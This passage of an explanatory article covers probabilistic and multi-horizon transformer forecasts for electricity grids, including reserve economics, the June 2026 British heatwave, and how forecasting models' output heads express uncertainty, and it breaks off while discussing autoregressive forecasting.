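# Probabilistic and multi-horizon transformer forecasts for electricity grids: producing, testing and using them

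## Why one forecast number is not enough to run a grid

Probabilistic forecasts for electricity grids predict demand, wind output and solar output as ranges of possible values, each with a probability, instead of as single figures. Grid operators, which keep supply and demand in balance across a country or region, use these forecasts to choose which power plants to run and how much spare capacity to keep ready. In recent years researchers have built many such forecasts with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. These models are usually multi-horizon, meaning one run covers many future times, such as each of the next 48 hours.

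An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy, so power plants, batteries and imports must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. If they supply too little, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls; if they supply too much, it rises. Britain's grid, run by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), operates at 50 hertz (Hz). *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, by Dyke, who directs system operations at NESO, gives the statutory limits as 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. In routine conditions NESO aims for a narrower range, 49.8 to 50.2 Hz, and at 48.8 Hz customers could start to lose their supply.

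Operators cannot raise wind and solar output at will as they can a gas plant's, so they plan around net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. The remaining plants, storage and imports must supply it. *Grid Insights Future Resource Adequacy* (2025), a guide from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, places the hours of greatest stress in the early evening in summer, when solar output drops while demand stays high, and on winter mornings before solar output picks up. A net load forecast inherits the errors of the demand, wind and solar forecasts, and the weather contributes to all three. On a hot, still evening, for example, demand can exceed its forecast while wind output falls below its own, and both errors push net load above its forecast. Yet *A Review of Probabilistic Methods for Defining Reserve Requirements*, a 2016 survey by Dowell, Hawker and colleagues, found that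 operators commonly treated these errors as independent.

### The timetable of decisions

Grid operators have to act before they know the net load. Plants that run on gas, coal or nuclear fuel often need hours to start and can change their output only gradually. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) give this constraint as one reason grids depend on forecasts. Each decision needs a forecast with its own lead time (the time between the issue of the forecast and the moment it describes) and its own time resolution (the length of the intervals it covers separately). The values below are typical but vary between markets.

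| Decision | Lead time | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance: which plants and lines may be out of service | weeks to months | days or weeks |
| Unit commitment: which plants to switch on, and when | 12 to 36 hours | one hour, in some markets 15 or 30 minutes |
| Reserve: how much capacity to keep available | a month down to a few hours | one hour or half an hour |
| Dispatch: how much each running plant produces | five minutes to an hour | five to 15 minutes |
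| Frequency control: automatic correction of whatever gap remains | none | seconds |

Owners prefer to repair plants in spring and autumn, when demand is usually low, but unusual weather can raise demand while plants are offline. PJM Inside Lines' *Operations Update* (2026) describes how PJM, the operator for much of the eastern United States, faced unusually warm weather in October 2026 with part of its equipment out for planned work. PJM issued a maintenance outage recall for 14 October and obtained an emergency order that let it run generators beyond the limits in their permits.

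Unit commitment usually happens the day before. It matters because a large plant that is cold at noon cannot be running by six. Reserve is capacity that the operator keeps available to cover forecast errors or the loss of a plant or line. It ranges from plants that respond within seconds to plants that need half an hour, and operators set the amounts at different times. When Dowell and colleagues wrote, Texas set its requirement for every hour of the coming month before the 20th of the current one, while Britain calculated short-term reserve for each half-hour about four hours ahead. Dispatch comes last and can only adjust the output of plants that earlier decisions have left running. As the hour approaches, the remaining options become fewer and more expensive: fast gas turbines, batteries, emergency imports and, as a last resort, cutting off customers.

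### One hour and two days

A point forecast gives a single value for net load between six and seven tomorrow evening, say 30,000 megawatts (MW). A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of possible values. If this distribution is normal, with a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW, net load has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 29,200 and 30,800 MW, and roughly a 0.6% chance of exceeding 32,000 MW.

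A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. The 90% quantile for this hour is 31,025 MW, so net load should exceed it one time in ten. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. For this hour, a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile, 28,684 MW, to the 95% quantile, 31,316 MW. Forecast providers often deliver a distribution as a short list of quantiles. *How Can Probabilistic Solar Power Forecasts Be Used to Lower Costs* (Hobbs, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example forecast from IBM's Watt-Sun system, with selected quantiles of the sunshine over Los Angeles two hours ahead. Quantiles are useful only if, over many forecasts, their stated probabilities match how often outcomes fall at or below them, a property called calibration.

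Two days can have the same point forecast of 30,000 MW for that hour but very different uncertainty. On the first day the weather is settled, with high pressure, little cloud and light, steady wind, and the standard deviation is 400 MW. On the second a weather front is due, nobody knows whether it will reach the wind farms at five o'clock or at eight, and the standard deviation is 1,200 MW. An operator who accepts a one-in-twenty risk of running short needs 658 MW above the point forecast on the first day and 1,974 MW on the second, but can't tell this from the point forecast alone.

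### The cheapest amount of reserve

A one-in-twenty risk is an arbitrary choice, and costs can replace it. Let *h* be the cost of holding one MW of reserve for the hour, and *v* the cost of each MW by which supply falls short in that hour. Let *e* be the forecast error, actual net load minus the point forecast, and *r* the reserve. The expected cost of the hour is

C(r) = h·r + v·E[max(e − r, 0)],

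where E stands for the average over all possible errors, weighted by their probabilities.

One more MW of reserve costs *h* whether or not it is needed, and saves *v* only if the error exceeds *r*, so its expected saving is v·P(e > r). Adding reserve is worthwhile as long as that saving exceeds *h*. Each further MW is less likely to be needed, so the expected saving falls until it equals *h*, at P(e > r) = h/v. The cheapest reserve is therefore the quantile of the forecast error at level 1 − h/v. (If *h* is greater than *v*, holding reserve is never worthwhile.) Dowell and colleagues give the same rule, that an operator should schedule reserve until its marginal cost exceeds the cost of lost supply multiplied by the probability of a shortfall. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy.

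With *h* at 5 dollars and *v* at 100 dollars, h/v is 0.05, so the reserve that minimizes expected cost is the 95% quantile of the forecast error. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 800 MW, that is 1.645 × 800, or about 1,316 MW. Adding this to the point forecast gives 31,316 MW, the 95% quantile of net load, so the operator could have planned to that quantile without using the point forecast. Planning to the middle of the distribution with no reserve would be cheapest only if a shortfall cost twice as much as reserve, and on real grids it costs far more. The same asymmetric cost function, called pinball loss, is used to train and score quantile forecasts.

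The rule also lets us calculate the cost of ignoring the spread. If settled and unsettled days are equally common and the operator cannot tell them apart, the best choice is to hold a margin of 1,538 MW every day.

| | Settled day | Unsettled day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve matched to the day | 658 MW | 1,974 MW | 1,316 MW |
| Chance of shortfall | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected cost of the hour | $4,125 | $12,376 | $8,251 |
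| Best single margin | 1,538 MW | 1,538 MW | 1,538 MW |
| Chance of shortfall | under 0.01% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected cost of the hour | $7,692 | $13,368 | $10,530 |

Both policies run short one time in twenty over the year, so an annual count of shortfalls would not distinguish them. With the single margin, nearly all the shortfalls fall on unsettled days, and the operator pays about 28% more than under the other policy. Dowell and colleagues point out that past errors measure average uncertainty, while today's weather may be much easier or harder to predict than average. Hobbs and colleagues add that the uncertainty can change from one hour to the next.

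### Where the rule stops working

The derivation assumes that costs are linear, that the hour can be treated separately from other hours, that *v* is known and that the grid is a single point, none of which is quite true.

The first MW short may cost a few hundred dollars in urgent imports, while a deep shortfall can black out a city. Suppose that the first 500 MW short cost 100 dollars each, as before, and every MW beyond that costs 10,000 dollars. With the same errors and the same holding cost, the cheapest reserve rises from 1,316 MW to about 2,150 MW. This reserve can no longer be calculated from one simple ratio, and it depends heavily on the far tail of the error distribution, where past data are thinnest. The normal distribution describes that tail poorly. Dowell and colleagues report a case study by Matos, Bessa and others in which assuming normally distributed errors, with a variance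 taken from past forecasts, led to more expected loss of supply than the operator would accept.

The hours are also linked. A plant that starts for six o'clock usually has to keep running for some hours, and a forecast error at six tends to persist at seven. A battery that can cover 1,316 MW for one hour may be empty in the next. Separate quantiles for each hour cannot show these links, so an operator needs scenarios, which are possible paths of net load through the whole evening.

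Dowell and colleagues call the calculation of *v* problematic because the harm of a blackout depends on the time of day, the season and which customers lose power. If forecast errors are normally distributed, a mistake in *v* has only a moderate effect on the reserve. If the true value is 200 dollars instead of 100, the right level is the 97.5% quantile and the reserve is 1,568 MW, an increase of 19% for a doubling of the cost. Many operators choose a probability directly instead of estimating *v*. European guidelines suggested enough reserve for 99.9% of hours, and Britain aimed to cover forecast errors on all but one day a year. Under the formula, the European target makes sense if a shortfall costs a thousand times as much as reserve, and the British one if it costs about 365 times as much. As far as the operators' published documents show, neither target came from such a calculation.

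The location of reserve also matters. Hobbs and colleagues point out that reserve is cheapest in areas with surplus generation behind congested power lines, where the operator would struggle to get it out. The operator may therefore buy enough reserve to meet the quantile but be unable to deliver much of it when it is needed. The quantile will be too low unless *e* includes the chance that a plant or cable fails, as well as errors in the weather and demand forecasts.

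### The case for a fixed margin

Operators ran reliable grids for decades with a point forecast and a fixed margin, for good reasons. The two risks that mattered then were the failure of a large plant, which was rare but serious, and errors in the demand forecast, which were constant but usually small. A rule such as "the largest plant plus a few per cent of demand" covered both. Regulators can check such a rule with simple arithmetic, market participants can predict it, and control-room staff don't have to interpret a probability curve. If the standard deviation really is 800 MW every day, a fixed margin of 1,316 MW is also the cheapest policy under the cost rule above, and a daily predictive distribution adds nothing.

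Dowell and colleagues suggest that more elaborate tools may not repay their cost until wind and solar reach a certain share of supply, which they say nobody had yet worked out, and that some operators might do better to spend the money on more accurate point forecasts. In 2014, the year of their figures, wind met about a tenth of demand in Texas and slightly less in Britain. The argument weakens as that share grows, because the spread of net load errors then depends more on the weather. The margin is also based on past errors, which become a worse guide to the next evening as the system changes, for example when wind farms are built in new places or people install rooftop panels that the operator cannot meter.

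### Britain on 23 June 2026

Britain's grid came under strain in June 2026 during a heatwave that reached a record 37.7°C. Wholesale prices passed £500 per megawatt-hour on 23 June, according to Young's *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (2026). That evening the frequency repeatedly left its normal range. NESO turned to the interconnectors, the cables that link Britain to its neighbours. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, lists an emergency instruction on the cable to the Netherlands and a request for emergency assistance on a cable to France in *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026), the terms of reference for its inquiry. The week's lowest frequency was 49.66 Hz, by Dyke's account, and no customer lost power.

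Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on an energy blog that is sharply critical of NESO, compares actual demand on the 23rd with the forecast from the day before. Demand ran above the forecast from eight in the morning, and by late afternoon the gap exceeded 1,500 MW, more than the 1,400 MW NESO must hold against the sudden loss of the largest single source of supply. NESO issued a margin notice, a public request for more capacity, for the following day. Young counts it as the first ever in summer. NESO had issued none for the 23rd, and Watt-Logic concludes from this that the operator did not see the problem coming.

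It is still unclear how much of the strain came from the forecast. The low frequency occurred between about 6:30 and 8:30 pm, when the published error was smaller than in the afternoon. NESO also updates its forecast during the day but does not publish the updates, and the 1,400 MW is a requirement for a different danger, so it does not measure all the reserve available. Dyke blames low wind, a shortage of available gas plants, high demand, interconnector flows and network limits, and does not mention forecast error. NESO's chief executive has since resigned, and Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) reported on 4 December that regulatory investigations were continuing. The safest reading is that a large forecast error reduced NESO's options on a day when it already had few.

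Watt-Logic puts the average error of the day-ahead demand forecast at 640 MW since April 2021 and at 800 MW in the first half of 2026, so a fixed margin tuned to the earlier years would already be too thin. If errors followed a normal curve, an average size of 800 MW would mean a standard deviation of about 1,000 MW, and demand would exceed the forecast by 1,500 MW or more in roughly one half-hour out of fifteen. An error of 5,500 MW, the largest in those six months, would occur less than once in a thousand years. Either the errors have much heavier tails than the normal curve or their spread changes a great deal from day to day, and probably both are true, but a single forecast number with a constant margin doesn't account for either.

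An operator that overestimates demand, on the other hand, can end up paying for plants it does not need. RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that PJM overestimated demand during the winter storm of late January 2026, with relatively high forecast errors. In September the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC published a joint review of that winter's storms. They found that the grid had performed well, but NERC's chief executive said the difficulties had brought it "close to the edge". The two bodies still want improvements, including better demand forecasting.

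### How a transformer produces a forecast

The cost rule works with quantiles from any source. The operators that Dowell and colleagues surveyed mostly calculated their quantiles from past forecast errors. None of the evidence on reserves given so far involves a transformer. A transformer can learn from many inputs how the whole distribution should shift and widen from one evening to the next.

Suppose a model receives the last 14 days of hourly net load, or 336 values. Many current designs first cut this history into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. If each patch covers 24 hours, there are 14 patches. The model multiplies each patch by a table of learned weights to get a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and adds information about the patch's position in time.

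The next step, attention, mixes information between patches. From the vector of each patch the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update patch *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of every patch *j*, entry by entry, and sums the products. The result is a score for each pair. An exponential function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

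w(i, j) = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The updated patch is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights depend on the data, a hot Tuesday can draw heavily on a hot Monday eight days earlier and hardly at all on the cool Sunday in between. The model repeats this over several layers. Patches also keep the cost down, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces: 14 patches make 196 pairs, while 336 single hours would make 112,896.

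Past net load contains little information about tomorrow's weather front. The model has to get that from covariates, which are inputs other than the series it forecasts. Some covariates are known in advance, such as the day of the week. Others are themselves forecasts, such as predicted temperature and wind speed, and a few never change, such as the location of a wind farm. Za'ter and Hodge describe the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which accepts all three kinds, and other designs that take only the history of a single series. A model limited to that history is unlikely to distinguish the settled evening from the unsettled one unless recent values already show signs of the change.

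The last layer, the output head, turns the model's internal numbers into a forecast. A head with one output per hour produces a point forecast. With nine quantiles for each of the next 24 hours, the same model returns 216 numbers, from which an operator can read off a value close to the level that the cost rule gives. The 24 hours are the model's horizon, the span of lead times that one forecast covers.

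Engineers can train a model from scratch on data from the grid in question, as Za'ter and Hodge do with the Temporal Fusion Transformer for Texas, or they can take a time series foundation model, already trained on many kinds of series such as retail sales, finance and weather, and apply it to the new grid with little or no further training. In zero-shot use, the model gets no training on the new series, and the engineer supplies only recent history to get a forecast. That would suit a new solar farm with only weeks of records. Za'ter and Hodge count more than 50 such models from recent years, but they describe the evidence for transformers in forecasting as mixed. In some careful comparisons, simple linear models beat many transformer variants on series with strong seasonal patterns. Electricity demand is such a series, because it follows daily and weekly cycles.

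## Choosing how the transformer states its uncertainty

The output head determines how a transformer expresses the uncertainty in its forecast. If two transformers differ only in their last layer, one may return nine quantiles for 7 p.m. tomorrow while the other returns a smooth curve or a hundred possible values. The cost rule requires one particular quantile, 95% in the earlier example and 99.9% under the European guideline, and not every head can provide it.

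*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts current foundation models into four groups by what they output. The same groups also apply to models that engineers train from scratch on one grid.

| Output head | What it emits | Training loss | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density parameters | a few numbers per hour that fix a curve | negative log-likelihood | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Toto 1.0 |
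| Bin probabilities | one probability per hour for each interval of values | cross-entropy | the original Chronos, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantile list | one value per hour for each level on a fixed list | pinball loss | Temporal Fusion Transformer, Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 |
| Sampled paths | random possible paths over the whole horizon | flow-matching or diffusion loss | Sundial, TimeDiT |

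The Chronos models come from Amazon, TimesFM from Google and Moirai from Salesforce. TabPFN-TS adapts a model for tabular data to time series.

### Parameters of a density

With a density head, the engineer picks a family of curves in advance and the last layer fills in the parameters. For a normal distribution it emits two numbers per hour, the centre *m* and the standard deviation *s*. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome *y*. For the normal distribution, leaving out a constant, this is

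log s + (y − m)² / (2s²).

The first term penalizes wide forecasts, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated width. If the outcome is 400 MW from the centre, the loss is 6.49 with *s* at 400 MW and 6.81 with *s* at 800 MW, so the narrower forecast scores better. The wider forecast scores better if the outcome is 1,600 MW away, with a loss of 8.68 against 13.99. Over many similar hours, the average loss is smallest when *s* equals the root mean square of the errors.

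The main attraction of density heads is that a formula gives any quantile. The 97.5% quantile of a normal distribution is m + 1.96·s, and the operator can compute the 99.9% quantile just as easily. The weakness is that most of the data lie near the middle of the curve, so the tail quantiles depend largely on the distribution family that the engineer picked.

A common alternative to the normal distribution is the Student-t distribution, which has a third parameter, the degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails. With a scale of 500 MW, the 97.5% quantile lies 980 MW above the centre for a normal distribution and 1,388 MW above it for a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom. Part of that gap arises because a normal distribution's standard deviation equals its scale, while this Student-t's is 1.41 times its scale. The last column below gives both distributions the same standard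 deviation.

| Quantile, MW above the centre | Normal, scale 500 MW | Student-t, scale 500 MW | Student-t, standard deviation 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 641 | 767 | 542 |
| 97.5% | 980 | 1,388 | 982 |
| 99.9% | 1,545 | 3,587 | 2,536 |

If the real errors follow the curve in the last column and the model has a normal head, training will set its standard deviation to 500 MW, the correct value. Its 97.5% quantile will be almost exactly right, by luck, but its 90% quantile will be about 100 MW too high and its 99.9% quantile nearly 1,000 MW too low. An operator who holds 1,545 MW to cover 99.9% of hours would run short in about 0.6% of them, six times the intended 0.1%.

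A mixture head is more flexible. It outputs the parameters and weight of each of several curves, and the forecast density is the weighted sum of those curves. Suppose that on the evening with the weather front, there is an even chance that the front arrives in time. Net load will be near 29,000 MW if it does and near 31,000 MW if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 300 MW in each case. A mixture of two normal curves can represent both outcomes, and its 95% quantile is 31,384 MW. A single normal curve with the same overall mean and standard deviation peaks at 30,000 MW, a value that will almost certainly not occur, and its 95% quantile is 31,717 MW. The operator would buy 333 MW of unnecessary reserve. Mixtures have no simple formula for quantiles, so software finds them by numerical search or by sampling.

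Among foundation models, Lag-Llama uses a single Student-t distribution, Toto 1.0 uses a mixture of Student-t distributions, and Moirai 1 uses a mixture of distributions from different families, according to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*.

Wind and solar output can't fall below zero or exceed the plant's capacity, but normal and Student-t curves give some probability to both. Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024), in *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, worked with 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. For DeepAR, a recurrent network, they chose a Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and so fits output as a share of capacity. For the Temporal Fusion Transformer they used a quantile list, which needs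 no assumption about shape. They point out that an assumed shape may not match the observed forecast errors. Even a Beta curve can't give a sizeable probability to exactly zero, a solar farm's most likely output around dawn, whereas a quantile list can do so by returning zero at several levels.

### Probabilities over bins

A bin head divides the range of values into intervals and assigns a probability to each, much as a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the bin where the outcome fell. To find a quantile, software adds up the probabilities from the lowest bin until the total reaches the quantile's level. If the total is 93% at 31,000 MW and 97% at 31,500 MW, the 95% quantile lies between them. TabPFN-TS spreads each bin's probability evenly across its width, which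 gives 31,250 MW here. In the original Chronos, each bin stands for a single value, so the cumulative probability rises in steps.

A forecast made of bins can take any shape, including the two peaks of the evening with the front, without anyone choosing a family of curves. However, its range and resolution are limited. It assigns zero probability to anything beyond the outermost bins, even though a record net load could fall there. Models reduce this risk by rescaling each series before dividing it into bins, so that the limits move with recent history. A very wide range would remove most of the risk, but with a fixed number of bins, each bin would be coarser.

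Cross-entropy also ignores how far the predicted bins are from the correct one. If two forecasts each give the correct bin a probability of 10%, they get the same loss for that hour, even if one puts the remaining 90% in neighbouring bins and the other puts it 5,000 MW away. This does no harm with enough data, since the loss is smallest on average when the probabilities are correct. With little data it can make forecasts worse, because the loss doesn't reward putting probability close to the correct bin.

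The original Chronos forecasts one hour at a time, drawing a value from the bins and adding it to the history before forecasting the next. Quantiles for later hours therefore require many repeated runs, which is slow, and errors can build up from one hour to the next. Amazon dropped the bins and the sampling in the next version, Chronos-Bolt, which outputs a list of quantiles.

### A fixed list of quantiles

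Quantile heads in transformers usually trace back to the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Za'ter and Hodge later trained for Texas. In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) combined recurrent layers, which read the series step by step, with attention over longer spans. They took the quantile head from an earlier recurrent network. For each quantile level, the last layer multiplies the internal vector of each future hour by a separate set of weights and adds a constant. Lim and colleagues used three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In one test, they used a week of hourly electricity consumption to forecast the next 24 hours for each of 370 customers, so each forecast had 72 numbers.

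The training loss for each level *q* is the pinball loss. With outcome *y* and predicted quantile *ŷ*, it is

L(y, ŷ) = q·max(y − ŷ, 0) + (1 − q)·max(ŷ − y, 0).

Suppose the model predicts a 90% quantile of 31,000 MW. If net load turns out to be 31,500 MW, the loss is 0.9 × 500 = 450. If it is 30,500 MW, the loss is 0.1 × 500 = 50. Both errors are 500 MW, but the loss is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast.

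This imbalance moves the forecast to the right level. Raising the prediction by one MW reduces the loss by 0.9 when the outcome lies above it and increases it by 0.1 when the outcome lies below. Raising the prediction therefore lowers the average loss until the outcome lies above it only one time in ten. At level 0.5, errors in both directions are weighted equally, and minimizing the loss gives the median.

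The cost rule for reserve is equivalent to this loss. If the forecast error *e* is the outcome, the reserve *r* is the prediction and the level is 1 − h/v, then *v* times the pinball loss equals the operator's cost for the hour minus h·e. The choice of reserve doesn't affect h·e, so a model that minimizes pinball loss at that level also minimizes the operator's expected cost, and no other head's training loss is as closely tied to the reserve decision.

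Most recent foundation models use the quantile head. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* lists eight that do and four that output density parameters. Moirai switched from mixtures to quantiles in its second version. TimesFM 2.0 combines the pinball loss with squared error. TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 were still among the main competing models in a comparison Amazon's researchers published in October 2026.

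*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with a modern quantile head. The model has 120 million parameters and predicts 21 quantiles for each time step, at levels 0.01, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 0.99. A 24-hour forecast of one hourly series therefore has 504 numbers, which the model produces in one run, without feeding its own forecasts back in.

Chronos-2 forecasts on an internal scale rather than in megawatts. It subtracts the mean of the recent history, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine. This function leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones, which reduces the influence of extreme outcomes on training. With a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 3,000 MW, an output of 0.35 at quantile level 0.9 converts back to 31,072 MW. The conversion preserves quantiles because it keeps values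 in the same order. If nine outcomes in ten fall at or below 0.35 on the internal scale, nine in ten fall at or below 31,072 MW. Converting a mean forecast the same way would not generally give the mean in megawatts.

Quantile heads have their own defect, called crossing. Because each level has a separate output, a model can return 31,060 MW for the 90% quantile and 31,020 MW for the 95% quantile, which would imply a negative probability of an outcome between the two values. Crossing is most likely when neighbouring levels are close together or when the inputs differ from anything in the training data.

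The simplest remedy for crossed quantiles is to sort them. Sorting never increases the pinball loss summed over all the levels, whatever the outcome. Another remedy is to change the head so that it outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of positive steps, which rules out crossing. Neither remedy shows the operator why the quantiles crossed, and frequent crossing is a sign that the model's estimates of that part of the distribution are unreliable.

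### Sampled paths

Sundial and TimeDiT generate possible paths of the series over the whole horizon, rather than probabilities. The user works out the probability of an event by counting the paths in which it occurs.

Sundial uses flow matching. In the basic form of this method, training mixes a real path *y*, for example 24 hours of net load, with a path *z* of random noise to get x = (1 − a)·z + a·y, where *a* is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives *x*, *a* and the history of the series, and learns to predict y − z, the direction from the noise to the real path, with squared error as the loss. To make a forecast, the program starts from fresh noise and moves it in small steps in the predicted direction until it becomes a plausible path. Different noise gives a different path. TimeDiT uses diffusion, a related method in which the network learns to remove noise added to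 real paths.

To get the 97.5% quantile for seven o'clock, the user sorts the paths' values at that hour and finds the value that 97.5% of them don't exceed. This requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. The paths also link the hours to each other, which separate quantiles cannot do. *Chronos-2*, in its extended version (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), states that the model gives separate quantiles for each time step and can't by itself generate paths with coherent links between hours.

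Sampling needs many paths to estimate rare events accurately. Even if the model has perfectly learned the distribution for the hour with a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW, an estimate of the 97.5% quantile from 100 paths will typically be off by about 200 MW, because only two or three paths lie above it. In about 8% of forecasts, no path does. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so reducing it to about 20 MW takes some 10,000 paths, each of which needs several passes through the network.

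The problem is worse at the 99.9% quantile. A set of 100 paths has a 90% chance of containing no path above the true quantile. The best available estimate is the highest path, which the outcome exceeds about 1% of the time on average, ten times as often as the operator intended. The same limit applies to any density or bin model whose quantiles come from repeated runs.

### Swapping heads on the same base model

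Published comparisons make it hard to tell how much the head matters. Lim and colleagues credit quantile outputs for part of their model's advantage on road traffic data, where more than 90% of the values fall in the lowest tenth of the range and a normal curve fits badly. But the models they compared it with that used normal curves also had different layers, so that part of the advantage may not have come from the head.

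Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, isolated the effect of the output head by replacing it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, YingLong and TiRex, five foundation models that are all transformers except TiRex. They ran a large collection of series through each model and stored the vectors that reach its last layer. On these vectors they trained four new heads per model: a normal distribution, a Student-t, a mixture of four families and, as a control, a new quantile list. The new quantile heads forecast as well as the originals, which suggests that the retraining itself did no damage.

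They then compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies on six datasets: online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime reports and patents. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated on all six. The normal heads were clearly worse in most cases, and their intervals were consistently too wide. Mixtures of five normal curves did as well as the other flexible heads, so the problem lies in using only one curve.

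Adler and colleagues suspect that a single normal curve isn't flexible enough. The earlier table shows how that could make the intervals too wide. If errors follow the Student-t with a standard deviation of 500 MW, the fitted normal curve widens to account for the rare large errors, and its 80% interval contains about 86% of outcomes. The same curve is too narrow far out in the tail, but Adler and colleagues tested only levels from 0.1 to 0.9, where one would expect to see just the excess width.

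For a grid operator, the result is reassuring about moderate levels but gives little information about the higher levels used to set reserves. A normal and a Student-t forecast can agree well at 90% yet differ by 1,000 MW at 99.9%. The experiment used no electricity datasets and did not test bins or sampled paths. All five base models were also originally trained with quantile heads, so their internal vectors may already contain much of what a model learns from the pinball loss. A density head trained together with its base model from the start might behave differently.

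If flexible heads are about equally well calibrated, quantile lists are probably popular more for their convenience. They are fast, since one run of the model gives every hour and quantile level, and they need no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Levels missing from the list

Despite that convenience, a quantile model learns to forecast only the quantile levels on its list. Ansari and colleagues describe the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 as the common choice in earlier pretrained models. If a shortfall costs 40 times as much as reserve, the operator needs the 97.5% quantile. A model trained on the common list hasn't learned that quantile, and its training would have been the same if the worst tenth of outcomes had been twice as far above the 90% quantile.

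Software can still return a number. The table compares some ways to calculate it for the hour with a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW, assuming every listed quantile is exactly correct.

| Method | Result | Actual chance of shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| True 97.5% quantile | 31,568 MW | 2.5% |
| Use the 90% quantile instead | 31,025 MW | 10% |
| Extend a straight line through the 80% and 90% quantiles | 31,289 MW | 5.4% |
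| Interpolate between the 95% and 99% quantiles | 31,657 MW | 1.9% |

Both methods that work from the short list leave the operator well below the target. A third option is to fit a normal curve to the nine quantiles and read the answer from that, but this brings back the assumption about shape that the quantile head was supposed to avoid. It gives the right answer here because the example is normal. If the true distribution were a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and the same median and 90% quantile, the right answer would be 31,857 MW, and a normal curve fitted by least squares would give an answer about 335 MW too low.

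The last row shows what Chronos-2 does. Its list of quantile levels includes 0.95 and 0.99 but not 0.975, and Ansari and colleagues fill such gaps by linear interpolation. In the upper tail this nearly always gives too high a value, because quantiles there spread further apart as the level rises, so a straight line between two of them runs above the true curve. The excess in this example is 89 MW, about 6% of the reserve, and would be 206 MW with a Student-t of the same standard deviation. An operator may accept that as a modest safety margin, but it results from the gap in the list and grows as the tail gets heavier. Even Chronos-2 has no quantile above 0.99, so interpolation cannot provide the European target of 99.9% or Britain's one day a year.

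An engineer who trains a model from scratch can avoid the gap by calculating h/v first and adding the resulting level to the list. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, this adds one set of weights to the last layer. An engineer with a pretrained model can use the approach of Adler and colleagues, leaving the base model unchanged and training a new head that includes the missing level. Their retrained quantile heads matched the originals, though they didn't try levels beyond 0.9.

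The amount of data limits how far into the tails the list of quantiles can usefully extend. A year has 8,760 hours, and net load should exceed the 97.5% quantile in about 219 of them and the 99% quantile in about 88. It should exceed the 99.9% quantile in only about nine, which may all come from the same two or three storms. Pretraining on many other series can help with the general shape of a tail, but not with how one grid's net load behaves in conditions missing from both that grid's history and the model's training data.

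## Forecasting many steps ahead

A day-ahead schedule needs a forecast for every hour up to about 36 hours ahead, while dispatch needs one for the next few minutes. A single transformer can produce both in two ways. In direct forecasting, the model outputs every future step in one run. In autoregressive forecasting, it outputs a block of steps, the software adds that block to the history as if it were measured data, and the model runs again for the next block.

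### Direct forecasts and their limits

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 all forecast directly. Toto 2.0, a foundation model from the software-monitoring company Datadog, can vary the length of its horizon. As Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toto 2.0*, the software cuts the history into patches of 32 steps, adds enough empty patches to cover the horizon and marks them as missing. The model then fills in all the empty patches at once. During training the software hides random runs of up to 16 patches, so the model learns to forecast across gaps of up to 512 steps.

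Direct models have a maximum horizon. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of forecasting models on energy data, tests horizons of up to 1,000 steps, the most that Chronos-2 supports. A thousand steps cover nearly six weeks of hourly data but only three and a half days of five-minute data. Khwaja and colleagues found that Toto 2.0's single-pass forecasts generally stay stable up to about 768 steps, though they measured this on synthetic signals. Chronos-Bolt outputs only 64 steps per pass and TimesFM 2.0 up to 128, so both become autoregressive at longer horizons.

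### Three ways to feed a forecast back

The next pass needs a history with one value per hour, but the previous pass produced a distribution for each hour. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to resolve this mismatch.

Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM use the simplest method, appending the median or mean forecast to the history and discarding the rest of the distribution.

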